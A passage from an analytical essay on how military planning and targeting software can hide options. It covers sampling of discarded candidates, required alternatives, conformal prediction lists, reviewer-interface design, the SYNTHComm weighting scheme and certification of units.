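Planning software can also miss options because it lacks data about friendly forces. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives the example of a target that requires four missiles of a particular type. The software finds a squadron with two suitable F-35 aircraft and two available pilots, but it has no data on whether the pilots are qualified to use that missile, because only the squadron has that information. It might propose an unworkable plan or leave out a good one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think getting such data is a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Much of it is in slides and spreadsheets, and the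 units that own it worry that others will misunderstand it or find mistakes.

### Sampling what the ranking discarded

A staff can find out what a ranking hides by having people examine a random sample of the items it discarded. Lawyers use the same method, which they call an elusion test, on documents that software has marked as irrelevant to a lawsuit. The Israeli check on Lavender did not include any of the names Lavender had discarded.

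A staff can check a sample of discarded items, find nothing relevant, and still have missed many relevant items in the rest. If it checks 300 and finds none relevant, it can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of all the discarded items are relevant. If the true share were 1 percent, the chance of drawing 300 irrelevant items in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. In the invented population of 100,000, the software discarded 98,110 people, and 1 percent of them is about 980. The software passed on only 900 relevant people, so the staff can't rule out that it missed more than half of the relevant people.

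The table shows what larger samples could establish if they also turned up nothing, assuming a reviewer needs one minute per item.

| Items examined, none relevant | Highest plausible share of relevant items | Relevant items that could still be hidden among 98,110 | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | about 980 | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 290 | 17 hours |
| 2,940 | 0.1% | about 100 | 49 hours |
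| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 30 | 167 hours |

The software in the example missed 100 people. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, the staff would need to examine about 2,940 of the people it filtered out. On average they would find three, which is enough to show that the filter misses people but gives only a rough idea of how many. Finding three would be consistent with anything from about 20 to about 290 missed people, or a recall between 75 and 98 percent.

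The staff can save work by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. In the invented population, 70 of the 100 missed people are among the 4,030 who would join the list under the looser setting. About 170 random draws from that group would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The other 30 are scattered among 94,080 people with very low scores, where the same chance would take about 9,400 draws. These 30 may be the more dangerous misses, because an effective disguise gives its wearer a very low score. A sensible staff would therefore sample both groups and report the results separately.

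These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every relevant item they see. If they recognise only half, the sample has to be twice as large. Reviewers may be less careful with items they know the software rejected, so the staff should mix discarded items with listed ones and hide which is which.

Sampling is easier to justify for images and documents than for people. Nearly all of the 2,940 people in the larger sample would have no connection to any armed group, and investigating them would mean spying on civilians to test a program. A staff could limit the check to data it already holds, but the check would then miss anything not in that data.

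When an algorithm ranks places to watch, the staff could send a small share of its drone flights to randomly chosen districts. This leaves fewer flights for places that look more urgent, but it gives engineers examples of what the ranking overlooks.

### Putting real alternatives on the list

Sampling can recover only items that exist in the data, so someone has to require planning software to generate options it would otherwise leave out. Talbert wants doctrine to require that a system show rival explanations, other targets and its own uncertainty, even if showing them takes time.

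For planned strikes, the minimum list of options could include one without force and one to wait for more information. Each would need an estimate of what would probably happen, including what the enemy might do. If "do nothing" appears as an empty row beside three detailed strike plans, the commander can't compare it with them.

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes how a staff might develop rival explanations. Software detects that a group of armoured vehicles is too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suggest that the vehicles may be a feint, or may be protecting something valuable such as an air-defence system. They then use the software to search for radio signals and supply trucks that would fit either explanation.

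Pfaff would have people score each explanation by how far it accounts for, ignores or contradicts the evidence. The list must include the null hypothesis, which here would be that the odd formation means nothing. Pfaff also borrows five questions from the philosopher Douglas Walton, including whether other goals deserve consideration and whether reaching the goal would have consequences that matter. Those two questions are useful because a program that searches for ways to destroy a target does not assess whether destroying it is a good idea.

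A required alternative can easily become a token one. A staff that wants a strike can write a hopeless plan for waiting, and software can fill the list with small variations on the top-ranked plan. One remedy is to group plans by type and show the best from each group. In the earlier example of one strike with fifteen launch times, grouping would move the one very different plan from sixteenth place to second. Someone still has to choose the groups, and a bad choice can also hide options.

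A second team or model can also write options without seeing the first one's list, which helps if the two tend to miss different options. The overlap between the lists can give a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one team finds 30 workable options, the other finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40 percent. If its 20 options are also 40 percent of all workable options, the total is about 50. Together the teams have found 38, which leaves about 12 unseen. This method, which biologists use to count animals, underestimates the total when both teams favour the same kinds of option.

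Wei and Shu's proposal would make it easier to add a second model, because every model's output would use a common format. But if that format only has fields for a target, a weapon and a time, it can't record advice to negotiate.

Software can also keep options open longer. The standard US process for planning air missions takes 72 hours, and planners lock the list of targets 36 hours before the missions begin. Adding a target later can mean moving aircraft from other missions, and each move can force further changes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to work out these changes quickly enough to offer late alternatives, much as delivery companies reroute parcels. If they are right, a commander could postpone some decisions until better information arrived. The danger is that a command will instead use the saved time to approve more strikes.

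### Lists with a known chance of being right

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can produce a list of possible answers long enough to have a known chance of containing the right one. It works best for questions whose answers people can later check, such as what a building is.

Suppose engineers have 99 past images of buildings, and experts later confirmed what each building was used for. For each image, the engineers measure how far the correct label's score fell below the highest score. They take the 90th smallest of the 99 gaps, which might be 0.12. For a new image, the software shows every label that scores within 0.12 of the top one.

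If the new image comes from the same mix of cases as the old ones, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the order. It falls in the first 90 places 90 percent of the time, so the list contains the correct label at least that often. The list is generally longer for images that are harder to classify. An obvious runway gets one label, while a doubtful building might appear as "barracks or school". The second label would give the officer a reason to apply the legal presumption that a building is civilian.

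*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), by Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of such lists. People classified items more accurately with them than with fixed-length lists that had the same guarantee. The designers of the firefighting game instead chose their cutoff by testing players.

The guarantee is an average over all cases. If 90 percent of cases are routine and the list contains the right label in 97 percent of those, the list can be right in as few as 27 percent of unusual cases and still reach 90 percent overall. Engineers can calculate a separate cutoff for unusual cases, but only if they have enough past examples. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble old ones, which may no longer be true if an enemy changes its camouflage.

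The method is much harder to apply to plans than to buildings, because experts rarely agree afterwards on which plan was best, and nobody sees how the rejected ones would have turned out. It also can't supply a plan that the software never generated. If the best plan was missing in ten of the 99 past cases, no cutoff can give a 90 percent guarantee. Engineers would then know to repair the generator before adjusting the list.

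### Slowing down the reviewer

The interface can encourage whoever receives a list to think about it. Talbert suggests that, where there are enough people, the person who finds a target with AI should not also authorise the strike. US practice already works roughly this way for targets that appear during an operation. In a small unit, a short break or a second check could preserve some independence. Talbert accepts that these measures take staff and time.

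Having one person find a target and another authorise it does not necessarily provide a second source of information. In Skitka's flight simulator, pairs missed as many unannounced events as people working alone. An authorising officer who sees only the finder's summary is unlikely to discover what it omits. Separating the roles would be more useful if the officer spent a few minutes with the raw evidence before seeing the proposed target. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers may check less themselves if they believe the system "already cross-checks everything".

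Talbert also wants systems to hide their confidence scores until the analyst has recorded a first judgment, because a number such as 94 percent can bias that judgment towards the machine's answer. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call these estimates "often dubious", which is another reason to hide them. A highlighted building influences the analyst even without a score, so a stronger version would hide the recommendation too.

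Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested that idea outside the military in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants swapped ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were shown the suggestion and an explanation straight away. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought.

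The result supports asking for a first judgment, but choosing ingredients is very different from choosing targets. The West Point cadets also answered before they saw any advice, and they still sometimes followed the AI when it was wrong. Users tend to dislike such designs, so most officers may soon turn them off if their headquarters allows it.

Talbert's least time-consuming proposal requires the decision-maker to state in one sentence, before authorising a strike, why the target meets the criteria at that moment. If they can't do so plainly, the authorisation pauses. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 rationales take less than six hours of staff time. Talbert admits that this may become a ritual. A command could check for identical sentences and ask for the best alternative and the reason for rejecting it. An officer who has seen no alternative would then have to write that down.

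Small details of the screen also matter. Talbert points out that if it takes five clicks to question a target and one to approve it, people will mostly approve. Making both equally easy takes very little effort. But Talbert doesn't think slowing down the reviewer can fully solve the problem if the software still presents only one option.

### SYNTHComm and the commander's intent

Annett and Giordano would have commanders influence the process much earlier. They propose Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm, which would write the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights before an operation. The software would then apply those priorities to every automated step, so the commander wouldn't have to approve each one.

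In *Synthesized Command & Control*, their Breaking Defense essay, they explain the scheme with an idea from signal processing. Engineers can split a sound into slow and fast vibrations and turn each of them up or down, as the bass and treble controls on a stereo do. Annett and Giordano treat a system's behaviour in the same way, with *f* standing for frequency:

- A(*f*) is what the system would do if left to itself. The low frequencies are things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and the high frequencies are quick reactions to local events.
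- W(*f*) is the weight that the software gives to each frequency, depending on the mission, the acceptable risk and the conditions.
- S(*f*) is what the system actually does after the software has applied the weights.

The natural reading is that S(*f*) equals the weight W(*f*) times the strength A(*f*). Suppose a drone has orders to guard a convoy and detects a suspicious vehicle. Guarding the convoy is a slow component with a strength of 1, and chasing the vehicle is a fast component with a strength of 0.8. With weights of 1 and 0.3, the results are 1 and 0.24, so the drone stays with the convoy. If someone raises the second weight to 0.9, the result for the chase rises to 0.72, much closer to the convoy's 1.

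The essay's figure caption defines S(*f*) differently, as "supervisory constraints", and describes influence shifting from supervisory control to autonomous response as conditions change faster. The text uses S(*f*) for the behaviour the calculation produces, while the caption uses it for one of the things that control that behaviour. An engineer would need to know which is meant, because a commander can set a constraint in advance but can only observe an outcome.

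Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. A child walking into a building is a fast, local event and should stop a strike at once. Software that weakened all fast reactions to protect the mission would weaken this one too. Annett and Giordano allow the weights to strengthen some fast behaviour according to context, which could solve the problem. But the software would then have to recognise what each event means, and the event's frequency helps little with that.

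The hardest step is turning intent into numbers. Suppose a commander orders a unit to hold a bridge and keep civilian harm low. An engineer sets the program to subtract 100 points from a plan's score for losing the bridge and 10 points for each expected civilian death. The program will then rank a plan that is sure to hold the bridge, with nine expected deaths, above a plan that loses it with none. If each death subtracts 50 points, the plan that holds the bridge will rank higher only if it has at most one expected death. Both settings fit the order, and the commander may never have thought about the difference.

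A staff could test the program's weights by showing the commander pairs of plans, such as one that saves a bridge but is expected to result in three deaths and one that gives up the bridge, and asking which is better. If the answers don't match the program's ranking, the weights are wrong. These comparisons take the commander's time before the operation, when there is usually more of it. The program could also show which plan would rank first under somewhat different weights, which would restore some of the alternatives that a single set of weights hides.

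The weights can become outdated during an operation. If the enemy crosses the river somewhere else, the bridge may no longer be worth anything, and a captain who understands the purpose of the order will probably see this. The program will still assign the bridge 100 points until someone changes the number. Annett and Giordano count setting the constraints as part of command, but they don't describe who may change them during an operation or how. A sensible rule would give each set of weights an owner and an expiry time, and list the events that require a new decision.

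An earlier version of SYNTHComm included more conventional checks. In April, Annett and Giordano called for compulsory human checkpoints before a situation escalates, transparent outputs, logs that others can audit, and levels of autonomy that commanders adjust to the risk. These measures would do more than the weights to keep alternatives in view, provided the logs include rejected options. The weights are another filter, though one that reflects the commander's wishes better if the staff sets them correctly. Neither essay reports an experiment.

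### Judging the whole headquarters

Pfaff focuses more on whether people and machines together understand the situation than on controlling the software. Pfaff argues that past accuracy is a weak guide to a plan's quality, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have relied on a false pattern. Pfaff therefore proposes measures of "fit", which cover how well the system represents the battlefield, helps people form explanations, and adapts after a decision.

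Several of these measures would help with omissions. Designers would check whether the screen shows uncertainty and whether the system can produce new courses of action when conditions change. Staffs would rescore the system each cycle and track the trend. Pfaff also wants designers to identify in advance which decisions need human intervention.

Pfaff suggests the F1 score for spotting anomalies, but it doesn't show whether a system's errors are mostly false alarms or omissions. The score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. A system with 48 percent precision and 90 percent recall scores about 0.6, as does one with the figures reversed. The first wastes analysts' time on false alarms, while the second misses more than half of what matters. A command worried about omissions should ask for recall separately, and it can't calculate recall without examining discarded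 items.

Pfaff also borrows a measure called cognitive resonance, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. A low score could indicate that the software has misunderstood the commander's intent. But a program could score highly by always recommending what the commander already wanted to do. To counter this, the measure should be used together with Pfaff's demand for rival explanations.

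In a CSET brief focused on people and organisations, Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders decide when and where a unit may use a system, that operators qualify on it, and that those involved in lethal decisions pass exams. They also want whole units certified frequently, an officer in each unit responsible for AI, and incident reports collected centrally. These proposals are the easiest to adopt because militaries already do similar things for weapons and safety.

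Repeated certification makes sense because a system can fail when its surroundings change. For example, Probasco and colleagues write that software trained to find flooded buildings in Houston may not work in Germany, where the landscape looks different. Examiners could also ask operators what their system tends to miss.

Incident reports often miss omitted options, because people can report only the failures they notice, and an option that never appeared usually leaves nothing to notice. A command would learn much more about omissions if units also had to file the results of their random samples, even when the samples turned up none.

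### When there are only seconds

Some decisions leave no time to compare options. A missile six kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, arrives in 20 seconds, which is too soon for an officer who needs 30 seconds to weigh the alternatives. Talbert accepts that some safeguards have to give way in missile defence and against drone swarms, where a delay can kill the defenders.

The commander can still consider alternatives before setting a weapon to fire on its own. The US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, a gun that protects ships from missiles at short range, has such a setting. Probasco and colleagues note that the Navy permits it only under strict conditions, and that crews follow a well-known protocol to turn it on. The decision to turn it on deserves a proper review that considers the place, the duration, and what else might be flying there.

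Automatic checks can also run in the time available. A computer can compare a radar track with civilian flight data in a fraction of a second and, if they match, hold fire or alert the crew. An enemy might imitate an airliner to exploit this, so the commander has to decide in advance how much risk to accept.

Whether urgency justifies skipping the review depends on what happens if time runs out. A ship that responds too late to an approaching missile may be hit, but if aircraft run low on fuel over a single highlighted building, they go home and the force usually loses only a chance to strike.
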